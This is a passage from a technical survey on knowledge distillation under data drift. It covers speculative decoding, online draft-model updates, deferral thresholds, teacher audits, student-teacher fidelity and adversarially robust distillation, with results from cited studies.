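TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. In the example it is 0.2, so the acceptance rate is 0.8.

The proof makes no assumption about the draft model or the source of the inputs, so the guarantee holds under any drift. The theorem for robust distillation, by contrast, required the distribution of inputs within each class to stay the same. But the guarantee covers only fidelity to the teacher. The system is exactly as accurate as the teacher, so it is usually wrong on inputs where the teacher is usually wrong.

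### What drift costs

Drift makes speculative decoding slower. Suppose users switch to requests on which the teacher gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, while the draft model's probabilities stay the same. The acceptance rate falls to 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5. If the rate α is the same at every position, and each acceptance is independent of the others, a draft of γ tokens yields on average

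1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens per run of the teacher. With four drafted tokens, that is 3.36 at an acceptance rate of 0.8 and 1.94 at 0.5. To get the speedup, divide by 1 + γc, where c is the time for one step of the draft model relative to one run of the teacher. If c is 0.05, the system runs 2.8 times as fast as the teacher alone before the drift and 1.6 times as fast after it.

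In real systems, adding a draft model can make generation slower than running the teacher alone. In *Online Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024) paired a draft model of 160 million parameters with a teacher of 7 billion. The pair ran 1.68 times as fast as the teacher alone at an acceptance rate of 0.8, but only 0.95 times as fast at 0.5. In *TIDE*, Park, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested a draft model trained on English with requests in Korean, Arabic, Chinese and French. Throughput fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 times that of the teacher alone. On a busy server, checking the extra positions also takes noticeable time. However, the operator can always switch the draft model off without changing the quality of the answers.

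### Updating the draft model on live traffic

Each rejection shows where the draft model went wrong and what the teacher's probabilities were, and the server has already computed both. Liu and colleagues proposed using this information to keep training the draft model after release. Their system stores the teacher's probabilities at each rejected position and, after every eight requests, trains the draft model to match them more closely.

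One experiment simulated drift with 2,000 prompts from each of four datasets in turn, covering database queries, mathematics, Python code and finance. The draft model's acceptance rate dropped sharply at each change, then recovered quickly. It eventually matched or exceeded the rate of draft models trained in advance on 70% to 100% as much data from the new task. On real chat conversations in five languages other than English, updating the draft model raised its acceptance rate by 0.1 to 0.2 with fewer than 2,000 examples.

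The paper's larger headline gain, a 0.1 to 0.65 increase in acceptance, comes from a different test, in which the draft models made two passes over each training set before serving any requests.

In *Training Domain Draft Models for Speculative Decoding*, Hong, Raju and colleagues (2025) compared training a draft model in advance with updating it during use, for teachers specialized in biology, Chinese and function calling (writing structured commands for other software). Training in advance gave acceptance rates 11% to 25% higher. They attribute this to the amount of supervision, since training in advance uses every token of the teacher's answers, while updating during use draws only on the positions where the draft model failed.

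The advance training used queries from the same datasets as the test, so this result is weaker evidence against the fourth view than it looks. Hong and colleagues measured an acceptance rate of 60.3% before any training. Training on 20,000 examples from a different collection of function-calling data raised it to 72.1%, while training on only 2,000 from the matching collection raised it to 82.6%. An operator with records of requests like those the student will receive should train on them before release, but that doesn't help with requests nobody foresaw.

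The teacher can also change. When Hong and colleagues replaced a general teacher with one specialized in biology, the same draft model's acceptance rate on biology questions fell from 60.7% to 37.5%. Operators who update the teacher therefore have to update the draft model too, even if users' requests stay the same.

Newer systems also learn from the tokens that the teacher accepted. *When RL Meets Adaptive Speculative Training* (Wang, Bie and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Aurora, built at Together AI. Aurora trains the draft model on a separate server and swaps in the new version without stopping the service. Under shifting traffic, it ran 1.25 times as fast as a well-trained draft model that never changed. Training on rejected tokens as well usually helped little, which fits Hong and colleagues' explanation. After about 10,000 requests, a draft model that started from random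 weights had almost caught up with a pretrained one, with 2.46 accepted tokens per check against 2.57. Updating too often slowed the service, because each swap disrupts it slightly.

TIDE monitors the acceptance rate to detect drift. When the rate's short-term average falls clearly below its long-term average, TIDE starts collecting training data. It deploys a new draft model only if acceptance improves. In the four-language test, this raised throughput to between 1.08 and 1.11 times that of the teacher alone.

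Park and colleagues point out that an update can arrive too late if traffic changes faster than the system can retrain. They also haven't tested whether the draft model forgets earlier kinds of request. Two safeguards in *SpecBlock* (2026) might help. One penalizes updates that move the draft model far from its original predictions, and the other restores an earlier version if the accepted length keeps falling.

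Another option is to keep several specialized draft models and choose among them. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Not-a-Bandit*, trained seven for each teacher. A Llama teacher accepted 7.89 tokens per check from the Python specialist on Python but only 2.94 on news articles, where it accepted 5.31 from a general draft model. A classifier that assigned each request to a specialist was 100% accurate on its test set. But when the researchers added an instruction to write two answers and output the better one, the classifier sent 98% of medical questions and 90% of mathematics questions to the wrong specialist.

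The paper's method, HedgeSpec, scores all the specialists on text the teacher has already checked, so it needs no extra runs of the teacher. On the altered medical questions, it averaged 5.56 accepted tokens, compared with 3.03 for the classifier and 5.23 for the general draft model.

### Passing uncertain inputs to the teacher

Many students must answer without having every output checked. A common compromise is deferral, where the student answers if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the input to the teacher. *Gatekeeper* (2025) trains small models for this by rewarding high confidence on inputs they get right and an even spread of probabilities on those they get wrong.

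Drift also affects the confidence that is supposed to reveal it. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, tested Gatekeeper with a small and a large image classifier. The small one was trained on labels rather than distilled, but the deferral rule is the same. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the pair was 92.2% accurate, compared with 94.1% for the large model alone and 75.2% for the small one.

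When light noise was then added to the images, the large model was still 84% accurate and the small one 67%, so passing the right images to the large model would have helped a lot. But the small model's confidence had become a poor predictor of its mistakes, and the pair's accuracy was about 19 points lower than it could have been with better deferral.

In another test, the images got gradually worse over 30 frames. The share that the small model passed on to the larger one fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%, when it should have risen. The small model's answers also changed less from frame to frame, so an operator watching only for erratic output would have thought the system was doing well. On CIFAR-100 under severe noise, both models were less than 10% accurate, so no deferral rule could have made the pair reliable.

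Even a simple subgroup shift can upset the threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers small, fast models, gives the example of a safety filter that meets a new wave of harmful content, so that 35% of its inputs are now unsafe. Suppose the share was 10% when the filter was trained, and that safe and unsafe messages each look the same as before. The odds that any message is unsafe then rise by a factor of

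(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.10 / 0.90) ≈ 4.8

A message that the filter rates 30% likely to be unsafe now has about a 67% chance of being unsafe. With a 70% confidence threshold, the filter still answers "safe" instead of deferring.

Labeling a few of the new inputs can repair much of this. The guide reports that about 50 labeled examples recover most of the lost calibration. In *Pause and Reflect* (2026), a threshold determines when language models answer, and it is set to keep their error below a target. With thresholds set on an easier dataset, two of the models had several times the target error on a harder one. Resetting the thresholds with 25 labeled prompts from the harder dataset brought error below the target in every case, though the models then answered fewer questions. The method needs at least 1/α − 1 labels for a target error of α, which is 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%.

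Without new labels, the operator can only be more cautious. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) sets one threshold on familiar data and another on two artificial shifts, then switches to the stricter one when it detects drift. This should reduce errors, but the proof of its error limit covers only data like those used to set the thresholds. *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (2026) similarly warns that its threshold, which caught 97.4% of damaged crops in Kenyan validation data, needs to be checked again in each new region.

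### Audits and re-distillation

An operator can avoid relying on the student's confidence by running the teacher on a sample of all inputs, including those the student seems sure about. *Online Model Distillation for Efficient Video Inference* (Mullapudi, Chen and colleagues, 2018) does this for a student that outlines people, animals and vehicles in live video. The teacher processes one frame in every 8 to 64. If the student's outlines differ too much from the teacher's, the system trains the student on that frame for up to eight steps. If the student then meets the required level of agreement, the system doubles the gap before the next check. Otherwise, it halves the gap.

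They measured agreement as the area where the two models' outlines overlap divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the kinds of object. These are the results for 30 videos, with the cost of the teacher and the training included in the speeds:

| Required agreement | Average agreement | Speed relative to the teacher | Frames checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75.5% | 17.4 times | 3.2% |
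| 80% | 78.6% | 13.5 times | 4.7% |
| 90% | 82.5% | 7.5 times | 8.4% |

For comparison, Mullapudi and colleagues trained a fixed student on a fifth of the frames from each test video. Even on those videos, it reached only 80.3% agreement with the teacher. They suspect that the student was too small to learn 20 minutes of varied footage at once. A student that is updated often has to learn only the current scene, which takes less computation than the larger decoder that Distil-Whisper seemed to need. On videos of driving and walking through busy places, where objects soon leave the frame, the updated student reached only 66.6% agreement, even with 11.9% of frames checked.

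Video suits this method because each frame resembles the next. A chatbot's consecutive requests may have nothing in common, so its operator has to estimate how often the student and teacher disagree from a sample. Suppose the teacher checks 400 random inputs and disagrees with the student on 5%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. A group that makes up 1% of traffic would supply only about four of those inputs. If disagreement within that group jumped from 5% to 50%, the overall rate would rise by less than half a point, and the operator would probably miss it. To protect small groups, the operator has to sample them more heavily, which again requires knowing which groups to look for.

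### When the teacher is unavailable or wrong

All of these methods need the teacher after release. Speculative decoding needs it constantly, so it can't help a phone that has no room for the large model. Deferral can send difficult inputs to a server, but this adds delay and fails without a connection. Audits are less demanding because the operator can save a sample and run the teacher overnight, but by then users have received the student's mistakes.

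A teacher's mistakes are harder to deal with. In Mullapudi and colleagues' study, the teacher's outlines were unreliable on blurred footage from cameras worn by athletes, and training on those outlines disrupted the student.

On Algerian television, the best Arabic speech student made far fewer errors than its teacher, Whisper. An audit against Whisper would count many of the student's improvements as disagreements, and re-distillation would then train the student to make Whisper's mistakes. Gatekeeper's design assumes that the small model makes every mistake the large one makes, which can't be true here. Human transcripts of even a few recordings would reveal the problem.

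*Bridging the Gap* (Khani, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a partial solution used in Google's video recommendation systems. The teacher keeps learning from user behavior and shares its new predictions with several students through a database. The students also learn from user behavior.

Copying the teacher was still risky because its predictions of a user's long-term value to the platform were biased. When the student used one output to fit both the observed value and the teacher's prediction, its error was 12.20, almost the same as without a teacher (12.21). Using a separate output for the teacher's predictions reduced the error to 12.15. In live tests, using a teacher four times the student's size raised engagement by 0.85% and satisfaction by 0.80%.

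Khani and colleagues don't compare this teacher with one that stopped learning, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from updating it. Few other operators could copy the arrangement cheaply, since they don't have millions of users whose clicks label new inputs for free. A hospital, for example, would have to pay pathologists to label cells from each new scanner before its teacher could learn from them.

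## Does the student follow the teacher on inputs it was not trained on?

People who rely on a good teacher and broad transfer data expect the student to keep matching its teacher on new inputs, but skeptics doubt it. If the student and teacher still rarely disagreed under drift, an engineer would only have to worry about the teacher.

### Three causes of disagreement

A student may disagree with its teacher because it has too few parameters to do what the teacher does. In that case, a larger student should agree more.

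The transfer data may also not determine how the teacher behaves on other inputs. Students can then match the teacher on the transfer data but differ substantially from it, and from each other, elsewhere.

Or training may fail to find a student that matches the teacher, even though one exists. The student then disagrees with the teacher even on its training inputs, regardless of the student's size.

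A small example shows how transfer data can leave the teacher's behavior open. Suppose a teacher scores images by shape and ignores color, and in the transfer data color always goes with shape (invented numbers):

| Shape | Color | Teacher (2 × shape) | Student A (2 × shape) | Student B (2 × color) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 (drifted input) | 2 | 2 | −2 |

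Both students match the teacher on the first two rows, so they have the same distillation loss. Adding the last row to the transfer data would rule out Student B.

*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li et al., 2022) gives the general rule for linear models. Each teacher score is an equation that the student's weights must satisfy. With m features and a constant, m + 1 non-redundant inputs are enough to determine the weights. A human label only requires the score to fall on the correct side of zero, which is true of many different models. Teacher scores therefore constrain the student much more than labels do, but there is no similarly simple count of the inputs needed for a neural network.

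### The founding experiment

Stanton and colleagues tried to find out which of these causes explains low fidelity. They trained most of their students on the teacher's outputs alone, so that human labels couldn't cause a student to differ from its teacher.

The first experiment was an easy case, with a small teacher network trained on only 200 images of handwritten digits and about 85% accurate. A student network with the same architecture was trained on the teacher's outputs for the full MNIST set, plus up to 700,000 more images of handwritten characters. It agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images and also copied its mistakes, so near-perfect imitation is possible.

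Students did not reliably follow their teachers on CIFAR-100 test images. A 56-layer student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it on less than 80% of the images, even with 50,000 artificial images added to the transfer data. When the teacher was an ensemble of five such networks, agreement was 84.5% with simple flips and crops as augmentation, and only 86% with mixup, the best of the many augmentation methods tested.

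Even these figures overstate how much the students copied. The control students, which learned from a separately trained teacher, often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

Limited capacity wasn't the main reason students disagreed with their teachers. Doubling the student's depth added only 2 to 3 points of agreement, and students the same size as their teacher also fell short. Training the student on images the teacher had not trained on raised agreement slightly, to about 85%. Adding random noise or photographs of house numbers to the training data made the student worse on every measure. This weakens the case for function matching, which treats any input as a useful point at which to copy the teacher.

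The main problem was optimization. With only flips and crops, the 56-layer students matched their teachers almost perfectly on the training images. But when Stanton and colleagues combined rotations, vertical flips and color changes, a student of a single teacher matched it on only about 60% of the images it was training on. Agreement on test images was still higher than with some milder combinations. Broader transfer data give the student more information about how the teacher behaves, but they also make the teacher harder to match in training.

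A smaller, 20-layer student had trouble matching its teacher even with flips and crops. It agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on 78.95% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83.3% after 5,000. The last 4,000 passes added only about two points, so even if that rate had held, the student would have needed more than 30,000 further passes to reach 100%. Adam, the other optimizer tested, did worse.

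A perfect solution certainly existed in this case, because the student could have had the teacher's own weights. The researchers therefore started students partway toward it:

starting weights = λ · (teacher's final weights) + (1 − λ) · (random weights)

With λ at 0.25 or below, the student converged to a poor solution. At 0.375, its agreement with the teacher jumped to nearly 100%. So the network could represent the teacher, but training from a random start didn't reach that solution.

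This helps explain the problem more than it helps fix it, since a compressed student can't start from a mixture that includes all of a larger network's weights. Starting the student from the teacher's initial, untrained weights made no difference (77.1% test agreement against 77.2%), although a shared starting point could matter more for language models. Distil-Whisper partly avoids the problem by copying the teacher's encoder, so the student doesn't have to relearn that part.

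All the test images in these experiments came from the same distribution as CIFAR-100 or the other training sets, so the results don't measure agreement under drift. They do undermine the usual argument for expecting it, which assumes that the student has matched its teacher on varied inputs. These students hadn't, even in training. They disagreed with their teachers on 14% of images from the training distribution, and the rate could be different on other inputs. The trouble with heavily distorted training images suggests that it may well be higher.

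The finding extends beyond small pictures to ImageNet photographs and film reviews, where agreement was between 80% and 91%. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) and *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) still treat the finding as current when discussing language models.

### Whether better copies are better students

Stanton and colleagues found that closer imitation sometimes lowered accuracy. When the teacher and student had the same architecture, the student could do better than its teacher only by failing to copy it exactly. When the teacher was an ensemble, students that agreed with it more tended to be more accurate, though not always.

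In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) argue that the link is stronger when the student has little data. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training images, a student trained on labels was 35.4% accurate, and one trained on teacher outputs was 25.5 points more accurate. With all the images, the gain was only 2.1 points. Across datasets and sample sizes, larger gains in accuracy went with larger gains in agreement with the teacher, although agreement never reached 100%.

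Part of this correlation is automatic, however. If a teacher is 74.4% accurate, a student can agree with it on at most 61% of images when the student is 35.4% accurate, and at most 86% when it is 60.9% accurate. Lanzillotta and colleagues compared each distilled student with one trained on labels, but this comparison doesn't remove the effect. A student of a different teacher would have been a better control.

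Evidence from language models points the other way. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled Qwen and LLaMA models and tested them on 19 tasks. They could compare the student's final answers with the teacher's on 14 of these. Agreement had no significant correlation with student performance on 12 of the 14, and a negative correlation on the other two, both sets of arithmetic problems (−0.63 and −0.37). Similarity between the student's written reasoning and the teacher's had no significant correlation with performance on any of the 11 tasks where they tested it.

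Students evidently depend on what the teacher provides. Distillation brought these students' reasoning closer to the teacher's than ordinary fine-tuning did, and when Ramesh and colleagues added heavy noise to a teacher's outputs, one small student's mathematics score fell from 55.9% to 5.9%. But how closely a student resembles its teacher is a poor guide to how much it improves. "Performance" here seems to mean the gain from distillation, and a student that already agreed with its teacher has less to gain.

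### Students that repeat their own teacher's mistakes

Any two accurate models agree on most inputs, so their shared mistakes are more revealing than their overall agreement. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) counted the shared mistakes of models that sort jets, which are narrow sprays of particles, at the Large Hadron Collider. The models' task is to pick out the jets that came from a top quark.

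They distilled six teachers into five kinds of student with about 200,000 parameters each. In all 30 pairings, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's false alarms than the same student trained without a teacher. These are the false alarms for one student, an ordinary transformer, with the strongest teacher:

| Background jets wrongly accepted | No teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
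| Jets the teacher also accepts | 211 | 235 |
| Jets the teacher correctly rejects | 303 | 100 |
| Total | 514 | 335 |

The distilled student made far fewer mistakes than the student trained without a teacher, but the teacher also made 70% of the distilled student's mistakes, compared with 41% of the other student's.

The study also included the control that Stanton and colleagues recommend. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to accept the jet if its own teacher did. So these students picked up errors specific to their teacher, as well as becoming more accurate in general. The comparison leaves out the easy inputs on which the teachers agree, which may explain why the result seems to contradict the CIFAR-100 control. The students also had 1.2 million training examples and only two classes to tell apart, which probably made the teacher easier to follow.

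Capacity did matter when the student was extremely small. Distillation brought a transformer with about 1,200 parameters no closer to the probabilities of its strongest teacher, which had over 1,700 times as many parameters, and did not improve its accuracy. A transformer with 16,000 parameters followed its teacher much more closely, and its accuracy improved a good deal. As with CIFAR-100, though, the test jets came from the same source as the training jets.

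### Following the teacher under drift

Ojha and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on drifted inputs. They distilled ImageNet classifiers on ordinary photographs, then tested them on altered versions, including sketches, silhouettes and images reduced to their edges. They counted how often the student and teacher gave the same answer, right or wrong.

Distillation increased the student's agreement with the teacher in nearly every case. On edge images, an 18-layer student trained without a teacher agreed with the teacher on 12% of images, and some distillation methods raised this to 30% or more. The gains were much smaller for some other styles and networks. On ordinary photographs, distillation hardly changed agreement, as Stanton and colleagues had found.

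This pattern arises because drifted inputs left much more room for improvement. Even when trained without the teacher, the student agreed with it on at least 75% of ordinary photographs, compared with at most 40% of sketches. After distillation, the student still disagreed with the teacher on about 70% of edge images, which is too often to count as following it.

A second experiment makes the same point with digits. The teacher learned from gray digits, digits on colored backgrounds and digits on patches of photographs. The students, which had the same architecture, saw only the gray ones. The researchers measured how similarly the student and teacher divided up the space between sampled images, with 1 meaning identically:

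| Test images | No teacher | Plain distillation | Matching an intermediate layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray digits | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Colored backgrounds | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Photographic backgrounds | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

A matched benchmark would show only the first row, so it would miss most of what the student gained from its teacher and most of the disagreement that remained.

The same approach raised accuracy on real photographs. When the teacher was trained on four image collections and the students on only three of them, distillation increased the students' accuracy on the missing collection from 54.3% to 71.8%. But in both experiments, the teacher had already learned the kind of input that was new to the student. The effect is less clear when the input is new to both. According to *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), earlier work had not directly addressed how reliable a teacher's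 predictions are outside its own training distribution.

### Which properties reach the student

Ojha and colleagues also tested whether particular habits of the teacher carry over. They trained a 50-layer teacher on images with randomly altered colors, so that it learned to ignore such changes. The student never saw an altered image. They then changed the colors of test images and counted how often each model kept its original answer:

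| Model | Same answer after a color change |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 92.5% |
| Student, no teacher | 71.3% |
| Student, plain distillation | 82.1% |

Distillation closed about half the gap. A student distilled from a teacher with no color training did considerably worse, so most of the benefit came from the original teacher. Soft labels made by adding noise to the correct answers brought only a marginal improvement.

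A teacher's weaknesses also carry over to its students. An adversarial image contains tiny changes calculated to make a particular model fail. Images that fooled the 50-layer teacher also fooled a student trained without it 44.2% of the time, and fooled the teacher's distilled students 48% to 52% of the time. In a similar test, images designed to fool an unrelated network were no more effective against distilled students than against students trained without the teacher, so the distilled students had become more vulnerable to their own teacher's adversarial images but not to adversarial images in general.

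When the teacher was a transformer and the student was a convolutional network, an older design that builds up an image from small patches, the student inherited little or none of these properties, even where distillation raised its accuracy. An engineer who chooses a transformer for its robustness therefore can't assume that a convolutional student will be robust too.

### The same answer for a different reason

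A student can agree with its teacher on every transfer input and still rely on something else, as Student B did. Wu, Lubana and colleagues, in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, turn this into a definition of successful transfer. Let z be the factors behind an input, such as an object's shape and its background, and g(z) the resulting image. A model f relies only on a set of factors I if

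f(g(z′)) = f(g(z)) whenever z′ and z have the same values for the factors in I

In other words, changing everything else leaves the answer the same. A student has learned what its teacher learned if both respond in the same way to such changes. If changing the background of a cow photo from a field to a beach changes the student's answer but not the teacher's, the student has learned a dependence on background that the teacher lacks.

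Wu and colleagues built images with up to three cues to the correct class: an ordinary photograph, a picture of clothing and the position of a small box of random pixels. They varied which cues appeared in the teacher's training data, the student's transfer data and the test data. When the box appeared in both models' training data, both relied on it and made little use of the photograph, which was harder to learn from.

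A student can also learn cues that its teacher never used. Suppose the teacher uses only the box to give correct answers, while the transfer data contain both the box and the clothing. The student can learn to predict those answers from the clothing. Its distillation loss will be low, but its predictions will differ from the teacher's when the two cues disagree.

In another experiment, the teacher had learned a difficult rule about strings of bits, and the researchers added an easy shortcut to some of the transfer examples. The student took longer to learn the rule as the shortcut became more common, but it failed to learn it only when every example contained the shortcut. Engineers who know about a shortcut may therefore need only a modest number of transfer inputs that break it, and the teacher can label these without human help. *HARD* (2023) describes a way to generate such inputs automatically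 by training a second model to alter images in ways that reveal what the teacher ignores.

Changing the loss function partly helped. One version also penalized differences in how the two models' outputs respond to small changes in the input, and the student learned the difficult rule faster. Another trained the student to produce internal features that correspond to the teacher's. It gave the closest match to the teacher's probabilities but lowered accuracy by around 40% when training stopped at a fixed point. Longer training might have made that drop smaller. Wu and colleagues warn against generalizing from these artificial datasets.

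### When a student should disagree

Low fidelity to the teacher isn't always a fault. If drift leaves the teacher wrong on 60% of inputs, a student must disagree with it on at least 30% of inputs to get its own error down to 30%. The Arabic speech models that outperformed Whisper, their teacher, on Algerian television also had to disagree with it to do so.

A student that closely imitates a flawed teacher can also inherit its uneven accuracy across groups. Ojha and colleagues trained a student to classify gender on a set of faces chosen to make it about equally accurate for every race. They then distilled a teacher that was more accurate on average but did poorly on one race. The student's overall accuracy improved, but it improved less for that race and was no longer about equal across races.

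With a robust teacher, the same disagreement is dangerous. Whenever the two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so

student's error ≥ rate of disagreement − teacher's error

If the teacher is wrong on 5% of drifted inputs and the student disagrees with it on 20%, the student must be wrong on at least 15%. The more accurate the teacher is on drifted inputs, the more of the disagreement comes from student errors.

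Drift can make a minor inherited mistake serious. In the jet study, the strongest teacher wrongly accepted about 310 of some 200,000 background jets, or 0.16%. Compared with training the student without a teacher, distillation added 24 false alarms on those jets and removed 203 on the rest, for a net reduction of 179. But if jets of the kind that fool the teacher became more common, and error rates on each kind of jet stayed the same, that benefit would shrink. Once such jets made up more than about 1.3% of the background, the distilled student would raise more false alarms than the student trained without a teacher.

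### The measurement that would decide

To settle whether a student follows its teacher under drift, researchers would have to measure their agreement on drifted inputs and compare it with that of a student distilled in the same way from a different teacher. The studies above each provide part of this:

| Study | Test inputs | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Stanton and colleagues | Matched | Student of another teacher |
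| Agarwal and colleagues | Matched | Student of another teacher, and student with no teacher |
| Ojha and colleagues, sketches and edges | Drifted | Student with no teacher |
| Ojha and colleagues, altered colors | Drifted | Student of another teacher |

The color experiment comes closest, but it measured whether each model kept its own answer, not whether the student gave the teacher's.

Suppose teachers A and B are about equally accurate and disagree on 300 of 1,000 drifted images (invented numbers). A's student agrees with A on 750 images and B's student agrees with A on 700, a gap of only five percentage points. If both students agree with A on 580 of the 700 images where the teachers give the same answer, then A's student agrees with A on 170 of the 300 disputed images and B's student on 120. Those agreement rates, 57% and 40%, are much clearer evidence that A's student has learned something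 particular to A.

An engineer can use the gap between the students to judge whether tests of A's robustness reveal anything about A's student. If there were no gap, distillation might still have produced a good model, but its behavior under drift would need separate tests. A promise about error depends on the overall rate of disagreement, here 25%, regardless of its cause.

Wang notes that studies of fidelity have not produced a general standard for reporting what a student loses. This comparison would be a reasonable candidate. It requires training a second teacher and student and collecting some drifted inputs. Human labels are needed only to check that the teacher is worth following.

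## Do changes to the data or the weights work as well as a robust objective?

Group DRO is designed for new mixtures of known groups, and in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tests it did slightly worse than ordinary training on unfamiliar kinds of image. Researchers have also tried to make students robust by adding images to the transfer data, training against tiny worst-case changes, averaging the student's weights, or changing how the loss compares student and teacher. Adding images and averaging weights help with new visual styles. But none of the studies below reports worst-group accuracy, so they don't show that these methods can replace group DRO for known groups.

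### Using the teacher to make new images

In *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) distilled CLIP, a large model trained on images paired with text. CLIP handles drawings and other unusual pictures well, but the researchers had only ImageNet photographs as transfer data, so they used CLIP to alter the photographs. They call this method discrete adversarial distillation (DAD).

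DAD first passes each photograph through a VQGAN, a network that rebuilds an image from a fixed vocabulary of visual pieces. It then calculates a small change that makes CLIP more likely to misclassify the result, and passes the changed image through the VQGAN again. This replaces the pixel-level noise with different visual pieces. DAD keeps the altered image, x′, only if CLIP still classifies it correctly. Leaving out the weights, the student's loss is

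CE(label, student at x) + KL(teacher at x ‖ student at x) + KL(teacher at x′ ‖ student at x′)

The table gives results for a mid-sized student, including controls that use only the new images or only the teacher. Discrete adversarial training, an earlier method, has no teacher and calculates the changes against the student itself. The score for corrupted photographs (noise, blur, snow and so on) is a standard measure of error, so lower is better.

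| | ImageNet | Renditions | Sketches | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 79.9% | 39.5% | 29.2% | 54.5 |
| DAD images, no teacher outputs | 80.2% | 51.7% | 36.9% | 53.0 |
| Plain distillation from CLIP | 78.6% | 51.5% | 34.7% | 61.5 |
| DAD | 79.6% | 65.1% | 46.1% | 53.2 |
| Discrete adversarial training | 81.5% | 47.3% | 34.8% | 44.7 |
| CLIP | 79.9% | 87.7% | 61.6% | 60.2 |

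DAD closed about half the gap to CLIP on renditions (art, cartoons and the like) and on sketches, while accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed. On renditions, the new images and the teacher's outputs added about 12 points each on their own and nearly 26 together. The calculated changes were essential, since rebuilding the photographs with the VQGAN without them gave 49.3% accuracy on renditions, lower than with plain distillation.

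The student also picked up CLIP's weaknesses. CLIP does poorly on corrupted photographs, and plain distillation made the student worse on them. DAD reversed that decline but still performed well below discrete adversarial training. The choice of method should therefore depend on whether an engineer expects blurry photographs or drawings.

The extra images can make small students much less accurate on ordinary photographs. With a ResNet-34 student, DAD lowered that accuracy from 74.5% to 63.6% compared with plain distillation, though it raised accuracy on renditions from 41.2% to 46.0%. Accuracy on sketches barely changed.

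### What the theory adds

Zhou and colleagues justify the new images with a bound on the student's expected loss r. If P is the training distribution and P′ the test distribution then, leaving out constants that depend on how smooth the two are,

r(P′) ≤ r(P) + w(P, P′)

Here w is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that examples from one distribution would have to move to form the other. If the training loss is 0.2 and w is 0.9, the limit is 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. If new images reduce w to 0.5 but raise the training loss to 0.3, the limit falls to 0.8.

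The engineer doesn't know P′ in advance, so the argument also needs a reason to expect CLIP's images to be closer to P′ than other images would be. The reason given is that CLIP was trained on more varied data. That is plausible, but the theorem only limits how much the two distances can differ. It doesn't prove that CLIP's images are closer, so the case for using them depends on the experiments.

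### Training against tiny changes

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, trained students to resist adversarial attacks, the tiny calculated changes that make a model fail, by solving

min over θ of E[ α · T² · KL(teacher at x ‖ student at x + δ) + (1 − α) · CE(label, student at x) ]

where δ = argmax over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of CE(label, student at x + δ)

During training, the algorithm changes each image in ten small steps that raise the student's loss, never moving any color value by more than ε. With ε = 8/255, the limit is 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The algorithm then trains the student to give the attacked image the probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. Like group DRO, this protects against a worst case, but here the worst case is a tiny change to one image instead of a new mixture of groups.

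The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack for MobileNetV2, a small student. Adversarial training means training on attacked images, and TRADES is a variant of it.

| Teacher | Teacher | Student, plain distillation | Student, robust distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 44.5% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | 45.8% | 5.5% | – |
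| WideResNet, TRADES | 56.6% | 21.7% | 50.4% |

The same student reached 46.9% with adversarial training and no teacher, so the teacher added about 3.5 points. Plain distillation sometimes passed on much of the robustness, but it was fragile. With the ResNet-18 teacher, giving the labels 5% of the weight in the loss cut the student's accuracy under attack from 38.2% to 9.7%, although accuracy on clean images rose from 76.9% to 91.6%.

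Robust distillation took 41 hours, while plain distillation took 5. A faster version also took 5 hours and reached 37.1% with the TRADES teacher.

The teacher that was 12 points more robust produced almost the same student. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trace this kind of failure to images that the student cannot learn robustly. They trained 60 networks of each design and found 5,217 training images that every ResNet-18 got wrong under attack. The count was 8,979 for MobileNetV2 and 1,559 for a large WideResNet.

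Their explanation is easiest to see with two classes. Let a be the teacher's probability for the correct class and z the student's score for it under attack. The loss is

a · log(1 + e^(−z)) + (1 − a) · log(1 + e^z)

If the teacher is unsure, with a = 0.5, the loss is lowest at z = 0, so a student that can't see what distinguishes the image already has the best possible score. If the teacher is almost certain, the loss keeps falling as z grows, and this student can raise z only by memorizing noise in that image. Lee and Chung prove, for a simple two-layer network, that this noise can eventually outweigh what the student has properly learned. They recommend choosing a teacher that is uncertain about the images the student can't learn, even if another teacher is more robust.

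### Certified students

A certificate proves that no attack within a given limit on pixel changes will work on a given image. A model that survives the attacks researchers tried may still fail against others.

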